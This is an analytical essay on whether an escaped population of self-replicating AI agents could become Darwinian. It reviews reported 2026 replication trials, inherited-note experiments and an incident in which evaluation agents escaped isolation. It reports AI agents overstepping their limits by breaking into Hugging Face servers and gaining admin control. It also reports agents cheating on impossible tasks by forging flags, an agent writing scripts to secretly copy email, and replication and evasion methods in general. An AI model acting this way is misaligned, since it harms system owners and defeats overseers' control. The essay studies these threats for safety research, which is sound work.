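# Signs that an escaped population of AI agents is becoming more Darwinian

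## What makes a population of AI agents more or less Darwinian

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with tools for acting on computers and usually files that serve as its memory. The agent's harness is the software that supplies the loop, the tools and the memory. An instance is one running copy of the model, harness and files. An escaped agent population is a set of instances that no developer or operator controls and that start more instances.

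An escaped population of AI agents could become enormous without evolving at all. Evolution by natural selection requires that instances differ, that their copies inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many copies each instance leaves. Living things meet these conditions to very different degrees, and so would agents. Four things could be signs that the population was becoming more Darwinian: copying methods that converge, memory and instruction files that new instances inherit, lines of descent that an investigator can trace, and heritable differences in how fast variants spread, where a variant is a group of instances recognisably different from the rest.

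### Whether such a population exists

As of late November 2026, nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining population of escaped AI agents. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts the year's events into types. Agents have broken out of their containment environments and into other people's systems. Sourbut wrote in October that full escape remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

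His running example is the attack of July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full administrative control of one. The intrusion was serious, but it did not establish a population that multiplied on those servers. A later round-up, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, also describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them.

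The public record may be incomplete. *AI wymknęła się spod kontroli*, a September article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, describes a Reuters investigation in which independent teams found traces of OpenAI's agents on at least 23 outside sites. The agents had set up message boards on old, poorly secured web platforms. The tests began in May, but OpenAI did not grasp the scale of the problem until late July. Sydney Von Arx, who led one of the teams, told Reuters that nobody knows how many such sites there are. A small population of running copies might also go unnoticed for two months, if message boards can.

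*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes how an escaped population could arise. Ånestrand (2025) gave a timeline for one version in *AI 2027*, a scenario subtitled "Rogue Replication Timeline". In it, somebody releases a capable model for anyone to download. Some people deploy it carelessly, while others give it starting money and instructions to copy itself, and the instances earn income and spend it on more computing. The scenario has about 100,000 instances in November 2026. That month has come, and nothing on the public record resembles such a population.

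In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute imagines an agent that, without a human sending it out, arranges to run on another company's hardware, either by paying or by going unnoticed. The article also quotes sceptics who object to the word "rogue" because the July agents were pursuing goals that people had set for them. They may well be right, but the definition used here depends on whether anyone controls the instances and whether the instances make more copies of themselves, not on their motives.

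### Weights and personalities

Two different things can get copied when an agent replicates. One is the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides the work of spreading by copying weights into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of wherever their owner keeps them, setting up on new computers, and staying there for long periods.

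The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that can replicate without copying a model's weights. A small set of text files defines an agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework runs it, and a language model supplies the thinking. To replicate, the agent only needs to copy the text files. The model can stay on the servers of a company that sells access to it. The author expects early cases to use leading commercial models this way, and to merge with the weight-copying kind as openly available models improve. Agents that rely on a hosted model are dependent on the hosting company, which can cut them off.

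This difference affects evolution in at least two ways. Weights copied exactly stay the same until somebody retrains them, whereas a text file can change every time an instance writes in it, so personality replicators would constantly and easily produce new differences. They would also share an environment that can change for all of them at once. If the host swaps one model for another, every instance starts behaving differently, even though none of them inherited the change from a parent.

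The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that heritability and fitness make no sense until one knows who is the parent of whom, and that biology has many cases where parentage is puzzling. In a review of the book published under the same title (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Daniel Dennett imagined a couple whose genomes a laboratory reads into a computer. A program shuffles the sequences as sexual reproduction would, and the laboratory builds the resulting DNA from scratch and places it in an egg. Dennett considered the child the couple's offspring. Godfrey-Smith agreed, though he denied that this made inheritance a matter of information, and he named retroviruses as the nearest natural equivalent. On either view, an AI instance that starts up from another instance's files can count as its offspring, even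 though only text passes between them.

Abrantes, in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, describes Godfrey-Smith's two options for defining a population in human culture. It can consist of the people who carry cultural traits or of the traits themselves. The same choice applies to AI agents, and the two options can give different results. For example, a useful note could spread between instances in unrelated lineages (a lineage is a chain of parents and copies) even if the instances holding it left few copies. This section treats instances as the population and defines an instance's fitness as the expected number of working copies it leaves, counting only copies that can copy themselves in turn.

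### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known recipe for natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, works mostly from a later version of it, which has three parts:

1. Variation: members of the population differ in their traits.
2. Heredity: the variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
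3. Differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring, immediately or in later generations.

Lewontin's original 1970 wording required fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strict. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Likewise, a variant of an agent might spread for a week through a loophole in a cloud company's sign-up process. When the loophole closes, the variant loses its advantage, but the population has already changed.

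Other cases are also a problem for the later wording. In one, individuals of type B die of a disease faster than individuals of type A, and none reproduce. The mix of types has changed, but Godfrey-Smith is inclined to say that culling alone is only part of natural selection. Anyone watching escaped agents would see this constantly, because every round of account closures that hits one variant harder than another changes the proportions before any instance has copied itself.

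Timing makes a different sort of trouble. Let every individual of type A split in two after one day, and every individual of type B split in two after two days. Each individual has exactly two offspring, so a count of offspring finds no difference in fitness. To see the difference one needs the daily growth factor λ of each type, which solves

$$1=\sum_x \lambda^{-x}\,l(x)\,m(x)$$

where l(x) is the chance of reaching an age of x days and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For type A this reduces to 2/λ = 1, so λ = 2. For type B it is 2/λ² = 1, so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Start with 500 of each, and after ten days there are 512,000 of type A and 16,000 of type B. The share of A has gone from 50% to 97%. So a count of copies needs to come with the generation time, the average interval between the start of an instance and the start of its copies.

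So many things meet the three conditions that they are hard to use as a test, which is a bigger problem than their wording. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) reports an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that commercial AI already meets all three. GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from one another, GPT-3 descends from GPT-2, and the market keeps some products and drops others. Boudry accepts that commercial AI meets the conditions, and observes that dogs do too when breeders choose which animals mate. Dennett is willing to include the songs on the hit parade. Whether selection by people has similar results to selection without them is a separate dispute.

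Not everyone would count commercial AI as a Darwinian population. Rainey, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's large models as having "persistence without descent", because companies retrain and update a system that continues to exist, and no parent leaves offspring. That seems the better description of a product line, at least to anyone who considers reproduction essential. But settling this question would not help much with escaped agents, which would have parents and offspring by definition. They would almost certainly meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution to some tiny degree as soon as two instances differed in a line of text that affected copying, so we could predict very little from the fact that they met them.

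### Godfrey-Smith's five parameters

Godfrey-Smith treated the three conditions as a minimum and asked how far a population goes beyond them. A paradigm Darwinian population has the features that allow selection to build complex adaptations. A marginal one meets the minimum and not much more. Computer viruses are among Boudry's examples of marginal populations. The most infectious ones survive, but many never mutate, and humans designed them. A population's place between the two extremes depends mostly on five parameters. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich have applied this scheme to commercial AI, using arguments rather than measurements. Applying it to escaped agents is only a proposal, so the agent examples below are illustrations.

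Fidelity of heredity, H, is how accurately offspring reproduce their parents' traits. The earliest self-copying molecules had a low H. Dennett and colleagues explain that when copying is too poor, adaptations are lost faster than they accumulate, and the result is an "error catastrophe". H is high among agents that copy weights or files byte for byte. It is low if each instance writes its successor a new summary of what it remembers, so that, for example, a trick for staying online is missing from the notes by the third generation.

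V stands for the abundance of variation. The cells of a human body have little variation because they all descend from one fertilised egg, which makes them genetically almost uniform. A population of agents would have a high V if its instances ran on different models with different prompts, notes and copying scripts, and a V close to zero if they were all unaltered copies of one download.

Populations also differ in how much their members compete. Abrantes defines the parameter α as the degree to which one individual's reproductive success affects another's. Single-celled organisms compete with their neighbours, whereas the body's cells have largely stopped doing so, except when they turn cancerous. Agents that depended on the same short supply of insecure servers would have a high α, since a server taken by one is lost to the rest. If computing were cheap and plentiful, α would be low. *Defining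 Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats reproductive competition as a core attribute of paradigm cases. Even so, types A and B above did not compete at all, and A still rose to 97%, although without competition the slower type, B, also kept growing. In Ånestrand's scenario, a stronger model leaks in 2027 and soon replaces most of the escaped instances, which is closer to what happens when resources are scarce.

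C, for continuity, is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, a map on which the height of each combination of traits is its fitness. On a smooth map, a small change in traits brings a small change in fitness, as when an animal with slightly longer legs than its parents runs slightly faster. On a rugged map, small changes have large and erratic effects, so a population gets stuck on a low peak with no path to a higher one, and where it ends up depends more on chance. Plain-language instructions probably make for a high C, because a model will usually do much the same thing when a sentence is reworded. A copying script probably makes for a low C, because one wrong character can stop it from running. Both are guesses, but an experimenter could test them without letting any agents escape.

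Finally, S is the extent to which reproductive success depends on an individual's intrinsic character rather than its location. The body's cells have a low S, because only sperm and egg cells can found the next generation, and they can do so because of their position in the body, not because they are better than liver cells. Among agents, S would be high if one variant spread further because it checked that each new copy worked, and low if the successful instances were those that happened to land on servers nobody was watching. When S is very low, the population still changes, but by drift, in which some lineages leave more copies by luck.

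Besides these five parameters, Abrantes gives three more that concern reproduction. One is the bottleneck, B, the narrow stage through which each new individual passes. A human being starts as one cell, and a personality replicator would start as a handful of files, which is also narrow. A change to one of those files could affect everything the new instance later did.

Populations can also become more or less Darwinian. When single cells became parts of bodies, they lost much of their variation and competition, a change that Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinising. The reverse also happens, as in the transmissible cancers that Rainey discusses. These cancers began as ordinary body cells, escaped the body's controls, and now pass from animal to animal. Different ones occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish. They have accumulated mutations and undergone selection over many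 generations, and Rainey counts them as Darwinian populations in their own right. They are perhaps the closest natural parallel to the process considered here, in which parts of a system escape its regulation and begin to evolve independently.

### A million copies of one program

A million exact copies of one program, doubling in number every day, would become about a billion in ten days. H would be as high as it can be, and V would be zero. If half of the instances vanished overnight, the survivors would be identical to the ones lost, so they would have no advantage to pass on to their copies. This population would be hardly Darwinian, even though it might be the greatest danger to the public on the internet.

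Godfrey-Smith notes that heredity in Lewontin's sense requires offspring to be more like their parents than like other members of the population. If all the agents are exact copies, each is no more like its parent than like any other agent, so even though the copying is perfect, there is no heredity of the kind that selection can act on.

Suppose now that the thousand instances of types A and B run the same model and differ only in one line of an instruction file, which makes A copy itself twice as often. After ten days there are 528,000 instances, roughly half as many as the other population had on its first day. But the population's make-up has changed because of a difference that copies inherit. Nearly all the instances are now As, so any later alteration that speeds up copying will most likely arise in an A. A responder who only counted instances would correctly conclude that the other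 population puts more immediate load on the network, but would wrongly conclude that it also carries the greater risk of adaptation.

### What the four signs bear on

No escaped population is known, so nobody has been able to check these proposed signs against a case where the answer was clear. The methods for reading them come mostly from evolutionary biology, epidemiology, artificial life and the study of malware. Inherited files would show that differences can pass from parent to copy, which is a precondition of selection, but a population could meet that precondition for years while every variant spread equally well. A family tree shows less, because even the million identical copies have one. Only heritable differences in spread come close to showing selection itself, and luck or human help can produce similar differences. None of the four signs reveals much about C, the smoothness of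 the landscape. Measuring that would require altering an agent's files a little at a time in a closed laboratory and recording how well each version copied itself.

| Proposed sign | Parameters it bears on | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging copying methods | V, which falls as methods disappear; possibly S and α | One way of copying is replacing the others | Instances of the same model may arrive at one method separately, or pass it around |
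| Inherited memory and instruction files | H; also V, if the files differ | Copies can inherit differences from their parents | Whether the differences affect copying |
| Traceable lineages | None directly, but estimates of H and S depend on knowing parents | Who descends from whom | Whether the lineages differ in anything that matters |
| Heritable differences in spread | H and S together, where there is some V; α, if one variant's gain is another's loss | Some variants leave more copies, and so do their descendants | Whether chance, location or human help explains the difference |

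## How agents copy themselves, and when copying methods converge

The first proposed sign is that an escaped population's copying methods converge. An observer would have to decide what counts as a method, because an agent has several parts that can each reach a new computer in a different way. A new instance needs a model (its own copy of the weights or access to a hosted one), a harness and a prompt. Its parent may also pass on other files, such as notes, scripts and passwords. An instance whose prompt doesn't tell it to copy itself might never do so.

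A copied agent also needs a computer to run on. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on how agents might replicate. A population could live on badly secured gadgets, break into data centres, or scam people out of computing credits. These are different copying methods even if the model, harness and prompt are the same in all three.

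*Personality self-replicators* puts the text files that define an OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. A model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about a million times as much. Most differences between copies would probably arise in the text files, except when a parent installs a different model in its copy, as happened in both of the main replication trials of 2026.

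### Trials on laboratory machines

In 2025, RepliBench mostly tested the steps of replication one at a time. Black and colleagues ran five leading models on its 86 tasks and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many steps and were improving rapidly.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had models attempt the whole process of copying themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum post about their first study, notes that the system copied its weights and harness and changed its approach when it hit errors. The system did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. In a second study, from March 2025, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including some with models of only 14 billion parameters. According to MINT Research's *AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (2026), a run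 counted as a success if the system moved the software it needed onto a second machine and launched the copy there without further human help. The instructions included a command to avoid being killed, so the result is much weaker evidence of what the systems would do unprompted than of what they could do when told to.

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, made the task harder by requiring a break-in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) describes its tests of agents in an isolated network of deliberately vulnerable machines. An agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to get login details, and start a model on the machine it had broken into, along with a copy of its own harness and prompt. Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B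 did so in 6 to 19%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in about 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026).

*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) repeats the claim that this was the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. The claim depends on treating hacking as essential, because Fudan's systems had already copied themselves without it.

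It also doesn't fit Opus and GPT-5.4 very well, because neither of them copied itself. Their makers keep the weights, so these agents installed Qwen instead. A Qwen child inherited its Opus parent's harness and prompt but not the model, which had given the parent most of its skill at copying. If Opus installed the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, and the child performed as that model did in the trial, Opus would produce a child in 81% of its attempts, but the child would produce a grandchild in only 33% of its own. The 81% rate therefore applies to only one generation, though the lineage would not necessarily end there, because Palisade found that a successful copy can go on to attack another machine.

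A success rate of 33% doesn't necessarily limit a population, because an instance can try again. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success 98% of the time. Attempts by the same model probably aren't independent, though, since a model that overlooks a flaw once will often overlook it again.

In the Live Science article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), outside experts were more worried about criminals using self-copying agents to automate known hacking techniques than about agents acting outside human control. A population that criminals still direct would not count as escaped unless they lost control of it.

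### Anthropic's trials on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published trials that used much less powerful computers. The Argentine news site Infobae describes a closed network of eight emulated Android devices, each of which allowed administrative access without a password. GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scanned the network, gained access to a device, installed a small model on it and moved on to the next. It reached all eight devices in four of five runs. No other openly available model in the trial completed the sequence, although *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also do it.

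With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28% to above 99%. The hacking was also made trivial, which is why Anthropic calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an account hostile to the company.

GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It is too big for a TV box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama, a model made by Meta. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the individual steps but often struggled to complete the process, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026). The Llamas were probably not working copies in the sense that fitness requires, because they could not have continued the process without GLM-5.2. Bonifacic (2026), in *What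 Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems, and this part of it does look a lot like an ordinary worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) with a skilled operator.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether a larger model could run on such hardware. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across them. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Infobae reports that setting up each new copy this way takes 71 to 150 hours, but Nairametrics estimates one to two days per new host, assuming about 0.3 tokens a second.

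Neither article explains the difference. If all of the time is spent generating text, Infobae's range corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per copy, and Nairametrics' to 26,000 to 52,000. So the two estimates may be based on different amounts of work.

The difference matters because the generation time can't be shorter than the time an instance takes to set up a working copy. If a population starts with one instance and every instance makes one copy per set-up period, then after 30 days there are about 28 instances if set-up takes 150 hours, 1,100 if it takes 71 hours and 33,000 if it takes 48 hours. At 24 hours there would be a billion in theory, but the devices would run out long before that. Infobae mentions a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf that grew past two million devices. Two million TV boxes would hold only about 133,000 copies of Gemma at 15 boxes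 each, and their combined computing power would equal at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

Anthropic projects that by the end of 2026, a model small enough to run on cheap devices could match GLM-5.2's performance in this trial. The projection extends a trend in a general index of AI capability, which the researchers consider a rough indicator.

### The effective number of copying methods

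An ordinary worm copies itself by the method its programmer wrote, whereas agents can work out a new procedure for each machine. In Anthropic's trials, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. A population of such agents might start with many methods and settle on a few, and a measure of convergence should reflect this even if the rare methods persist at low levels.

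One suitable measure is the effective number of methods,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where p_i is the share of copying events that use method i. The sum is the chance that two copying events, picked at random, used the same method. Ecologists use the same formula for the diversity of species and call it the inverse Simpson index. Convergence here means a fall in N_eff.

Suppose a population uses four copying methods, each for 25% of its copies. The squared shares sum to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so the effective number of methods is 1/0.25 = 4. Later, one method accounts for 85% of copies and the other three for 5% each. The squared shares now sum to 0.7225 + 0.0075 = 0.73, so the effective number has fallen to about 1.4, even though the population still uses four methods.

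Convergence has a broader meaning here than in biology, where it usually refers to unrelated lineages evolving similar traits separately, as sharks and dolphins did with their body shape. N_eff falls in the same way whether the instances arrived at a method separately, inherited it or picked it up from each other.

Whether copying methods appear to converge depends on how finely the observer sorts them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes agents with conflicting tasks that sabotaged one another. One, running on Opus 4.8, planned to give its script a new random name at every deployment so that rivals would not find it. An observer who sorted methods by file name would count a new one each time, even though the method had not changed. Sorting by what the procedure does would be better, but it requires much more access to the machines.

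Small samples also make a population look more converged than it is. If four methods are equally common and an observer sees only four copying events, the expected sum of squares is about 0.44 instead of 0.25, which corresponds to an effective number of 2.3 methods. With 100 events, the effective number would be 3.9.

Nobody seems to have applied this measure to copying by AI agents. The Palisade and Anthropic trials are not much use for it, because the experimenters chose the ways in and left the agents little room to develop different ones. *Self-replication AI already can do it*, a forum post that apparently summarises one of the Fudan studies, reports that different models used different methods, and that even the same model used different methods in different runs. This is some evidence that agents running on the same model don't automatically copy themselves in the same way.

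### What a shared standard would do

Convergence on a standard copying procedure could make a population more Darwinian by raising H, the fidelity of heredity. If each instance improvises its copying, one might omit the notes, another might put the instructions where the new harness doesn't load them, and a third might leave out a script. A standard procedure could specify which files to include, where to put them and how to check that the copy has read them.

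For example, suppose a useful instruction has a 90% chance of surviving each improvised copy, and therefore a 35% chance of surviving ten generations. If a standard procedure raises the chance per copy to 99%, the chance of surviving ten generations rises to 90%. With improvised copying, a variant that copied itself slightly faster because of that instruction would usually lose its advantage before spreading far. These numbers are made up, but a laboratory could measure the real ones by letting harmless agents brief their successors in a closed environment and checking which instructions survived.

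Convergence on one copying method may well matter to evolution, but it is weak evidence that evolution is already happening, because several ordinary events would produce it even if no method were better than the rest.

One reason agents may use the same copying method is that they share a founder. If a single escaped instance started the whole population, every instance begins with that founder's method, and the effective number of methods (N_eff) is 1 from the first day. If there were four founders with four methods, N_eff can still fall by drift, because one founder's descendants, still using its method, may come to make up 85% of the population by luck.

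N_eff could also fall because somebody publishes a reliable script for moving agents between computers. Instances in unrelated lineages might adopt it within a week, and N_eff would plunge while every lineage went on leaving as many copies as before. Defenders could cause a fall too, by blocking every way in except one. If every instance can switch to the remaining method, they all switch, and no lineage has to gain on any other.

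### The habits of one base model

Instances of one model might also choose the same method because their reasoning is similar. Anthropic's August study partly supports this. It describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that agents with the same model, harness and context tend to act the same way even when they have a huge range of options. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working version of the code) the identical name "mvp-game-loop". None had inherited the name from a parent. The effective number of names was between 1.9, if the other twelve agents all chose the same alternative, and 2.7, if they all chose different names, which is very low for a choice with practically unlimited options.

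Agents converged in other experiments too. When they could build anything they considered impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program. In a pricing game, agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, without any direct messages. An escaped population could presumably converge on a copying method the same way, by looking at what other instances had left behind.

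But Anthropic did not test copying methods, and it expects agents in the wild to vary more than its own did, since they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes. In one of its experiments, 45 agents with an identical prompt and a shared forum looked for security flaws in software, and they still learned to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The Fudan observation that agents used different methods in different runs is also hard to reconcile with strong conformity. Perhaps agents coincide on quick, open choices like names but diverge in long tasks, where an early error leads each to a different approach. Nobody has tested this guess on replication.

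Researchers could measure fairly cheaply how much convergence the model alone accounts for. They could start many instances of one model in closed environments with no contact between them, give each the same harmless task of setting up a successor, and record which methods they choose. If the isolated instances already have an effective number of 1.4 methods, the same figure in an escaped population would not be evidence of selection. A fall from 4 to 1.4 among instances of that same model would be more suggestive of selection, though one founder's chance success or a public tool could also explain it.

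### The genetic code as a test case

Nearly all organisms translate the same three-letter sequences in their genes into the same amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that this genetic code could be a frozen accident, inherited from a common ancestor of all living things and preserved because any later change would have garbled too many proteins at once.

*Collective Evolution and the Genetic Code* (Vetsigian, Woese and Goldenfeld, 2006) proposes a different explanation for the shared genetic code. It argues that early organisms exchanged genes extensively with organisms that were not their parents or offspring. A borrowed gene is only useful if the borrower reads it in much the same way as the donor did. Organisms with a widely used code could therefore benefit from more of their neighbours' genes, which made the codes converge. In the paper's computer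 simulations, populations that exchanged genes converged on a single code, while those that didn't kept a variety of codes. On this account, the common code came before separate lineages, which pass genes mainly from parent to offspring.

If agents followed the same order, their methods would converge while unrelated instances were still freely exchanging files. Biologists call such exchange horizontal transmission, as opposed to vertical transmission from parent to copy. The instances would not yet form lineages with lasting differences, so it would be too early to take the fall in N_eff as proof of a strongly Darwinian population. The fall could still be a useful warning, because a common format would make it easier for later improvements to spread and persist. In the theory, selection among codes also helped shape the one that prevailed, because some codes cope better with errors than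 others, but the organisms evolved more as a community than as competing lines of descent.

The comparison is imperfect because the genetic code is a system for reading information, and its closest equivalent among agents is the language and format of their files. People had mostly settled these before any agent could escape, so an escaped population would start with much of its common code in place. Language models can already read plain English and common programming languages, so an instance of one model can usually understand a note written by an instance of another.

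Agents may not converge on a single way of reaching new computers. An instance that rents servers gains little when other instances do the same, and it may lose, because defenders concentrate on the most common method. Rare methods would then do better because they were rare, which biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection, and several methods could persist for as long as defenders kept responding. In that case selection would be strong, but N_eff would stay high. A population can therefore be evolving even if its methods don't converge.

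### When convergence removes variation

The more faithfully a standard procedure copies everything, the fewer new differences it creates. If it reproduces every file exactly and no instance edits its files afterwards, no new variation arises, and the existing variation shrinks as lineages die out. The population then approaches the million identical copies described earlier. Selection may push populations some way in this direction, since the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze has found that selection lowers mutation rates. So when the effective number of methods falls, the population may be moving towards the paradigm Darwinian case or away from it.

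To tell whether a population whose copying methods have converged still has variation for selection to act on, an observer would have to measure the variety of what the instances copy separately from the variety of how they copy it. The effective number, N_eff, can be calculated with the same formula for both. Suppose two populations have each fallen to an N_eff of 1.1 for copying methods. In the first, N_eff for instruction files is also 1.1, so nearly every instance has the same instructions and selection has almost nothing to act on. In the second, N_eff for instruction files is 200, and the standard copying method passes each version on intact. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* (2026) reports that Qwen instances in Anthropic's October trials succeeded more often after reading notes left by earlier ones, so some of those versions might well affect copying.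 An observer who tracked only the copying methods could not tell the two populations apart, even though the second has far more variation for selection to act on.

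## Memory and instruction files passed between instances

Among present-day agents, the most likely carriers of heritable differences are inherited files: the memory, notes, prompts and instructions that a new instance receives from an earlier one. The files that define an agent in *Personality self-replicators* hold only about 8,000 words, and the agent can rewrite any of them as it works. A model's weights are much harder to change. Exact copying leaves them unchanged, though a parent might compress them to fit a smaller machine. It could also retrain them, but retraining takes far more memory and computing power than running a model, and a population running on cheap devices would rarely have enough of either.

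### How a lesson passes from parent to copy

An instance might be setting up a copy of itself on an unfamiliar computer when the model runs out of memory and crashes. The instance tries a setting that uses less memory, and the model runs. It records the setting in its notes, sends its files to the new computer and starts the copy. The copy's harness loads the notes, so when the copy later sets up a third instance, it uses the lower-memory setting from the start. The copy also edits the notes, perhaps adding that the setting is too slow on one type of machine and deleting a paragraph it considers useless.

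The lesson about memory can disappear at almost any point in this cycle. The parent might not write it down or might fail to pass on the file, and the copy might read it and do something else. A model can take in only so much text at once, so every lineage eventually has to shorten its notes and lose something. Each instance also adds its own differences. A population that went through this cycle would have plenty of variation, but how faithfully it passed on traits would depend on how carefully instances edited their notes.

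Palisade Research's trials contained only part of the cycle. Each agent gave its copy a harness and a prompt, but the researchers had supplied both, so the copies inherited text but nothing that an earlier agent had learned.

### Anthropic's notes experiment

Anthropic has tested whether inherited notes help. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports an experiment from the October trials on household devices, in which instances of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for their successors. Infobae and the Czech news site Centrum.cz report that the instances succeeded in setting up a model 45% of the time in the first generation and 61% to 84% of the time in later ones. Digital Trends reports that the 84% rate was in the fifth generation.

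Neither Infobae nor Centrum.cz gives the number of trials per generation, which greatly affects how strong the evidence is. With 20 trials in each generation, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between 45% and 61%, but rarely one as large as that between 45% and 84%. With 100 trials, even the smaller gap would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The order of the results adds little evidence, because if there were five generations and the notes had no effect, the first generation would still do worst one time in five.

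The two reports don't mention a control group either. Without one, we can't rule out that the later generations did better because their devices happened to be easier. A good control would be a series of instances that worked on the same devices in the same order but received no notes, or equally long notes about something irrelevant. Another result from the trials partly substitutes for a control. Infobae reports that the small model did no better when it could ask Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, for advice, apparently because it didn't know what to ask. This suggests that not just any extra help would have worked, and that the notes were useful because they answered questions the new instance would not have thought to ask.

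The press describes the notes as simply accumulating. Neither report mentions anyone discarding bad notes, or successful instances getting more successors than unsuccessful ones. Centrum.cz attributes the improvement to the model learning from its own failures. If that is right, instances that failed to set up a model still passed notes to the next generation. An instance in the wild could do that only if it survived the failure and succeeded at a later attempt. The rise from 45% to as much as 84% is therefore evidence of inherited learning but not of selection, because the success rate could rise without any variant replacing another.

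The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the trials and considered the set-up engineered to succeed. Centrum.cz divides replication into five steps: finding a target, gaining the right to run code on it, transferring the model and its supporting code, getting the model to run, and repeating the process from the new device. The notes experiment measured only the fourth, getting the model to run. If the other steps stayed as hard as before, raising the success rate of this step from 45% to 84% would multiply the number of completed copies by about 1.9, and raising it to 61% would multiply them by about 1.4.

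But Kurtzer's objection doesn't much affect the finding about inheritance, because an instance can benefit from its predecessor's notes whether the predecessor or a researcher started it. The objection matters more to the word "generation", which here may mean only a place in a sequence that people arranged.

Inherited learning of this sort could be fairly quick even on poor hardware. According to Centrum.cz, a model smaller than Gemma took 28 to 51 hours to get running, which probably explains why press estimates of set-up time conflict. At that speed, five set-ups in a row would take about 6 to 11 days.

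### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents passed each other far more information than the Qwen instances did, but none of them was another's parent, because OpenAI had launched them all. They were part of an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

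METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated began communicating through an internal repository from which they installed software. Some agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to cheat and noticed traces of the others in it. On the evening of 8 July, one agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, used the repository to set up a message board. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

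These numbers are approximate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained the messages along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. They could not read so much material, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the communication.

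The board spread useful discoveries very effectively. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, and any of them could then produce the flag for its own task. This was horizontal transmission, which affects a population very differently from vertical transmission.

For example, suppose 1% of an escaped population discovers a trick that lets an instance leave three copies per generation instead of two. If the trick passes only from parent to copy, the discoverers' descendants will make up 37% of the population after ten generations. If the discoverers instead post the trick on a board that everyone reads, every instance leaves three copies. The population then grows faster, but no lineage gains on any other, and the discoverers' descendants remain 1% of the population.

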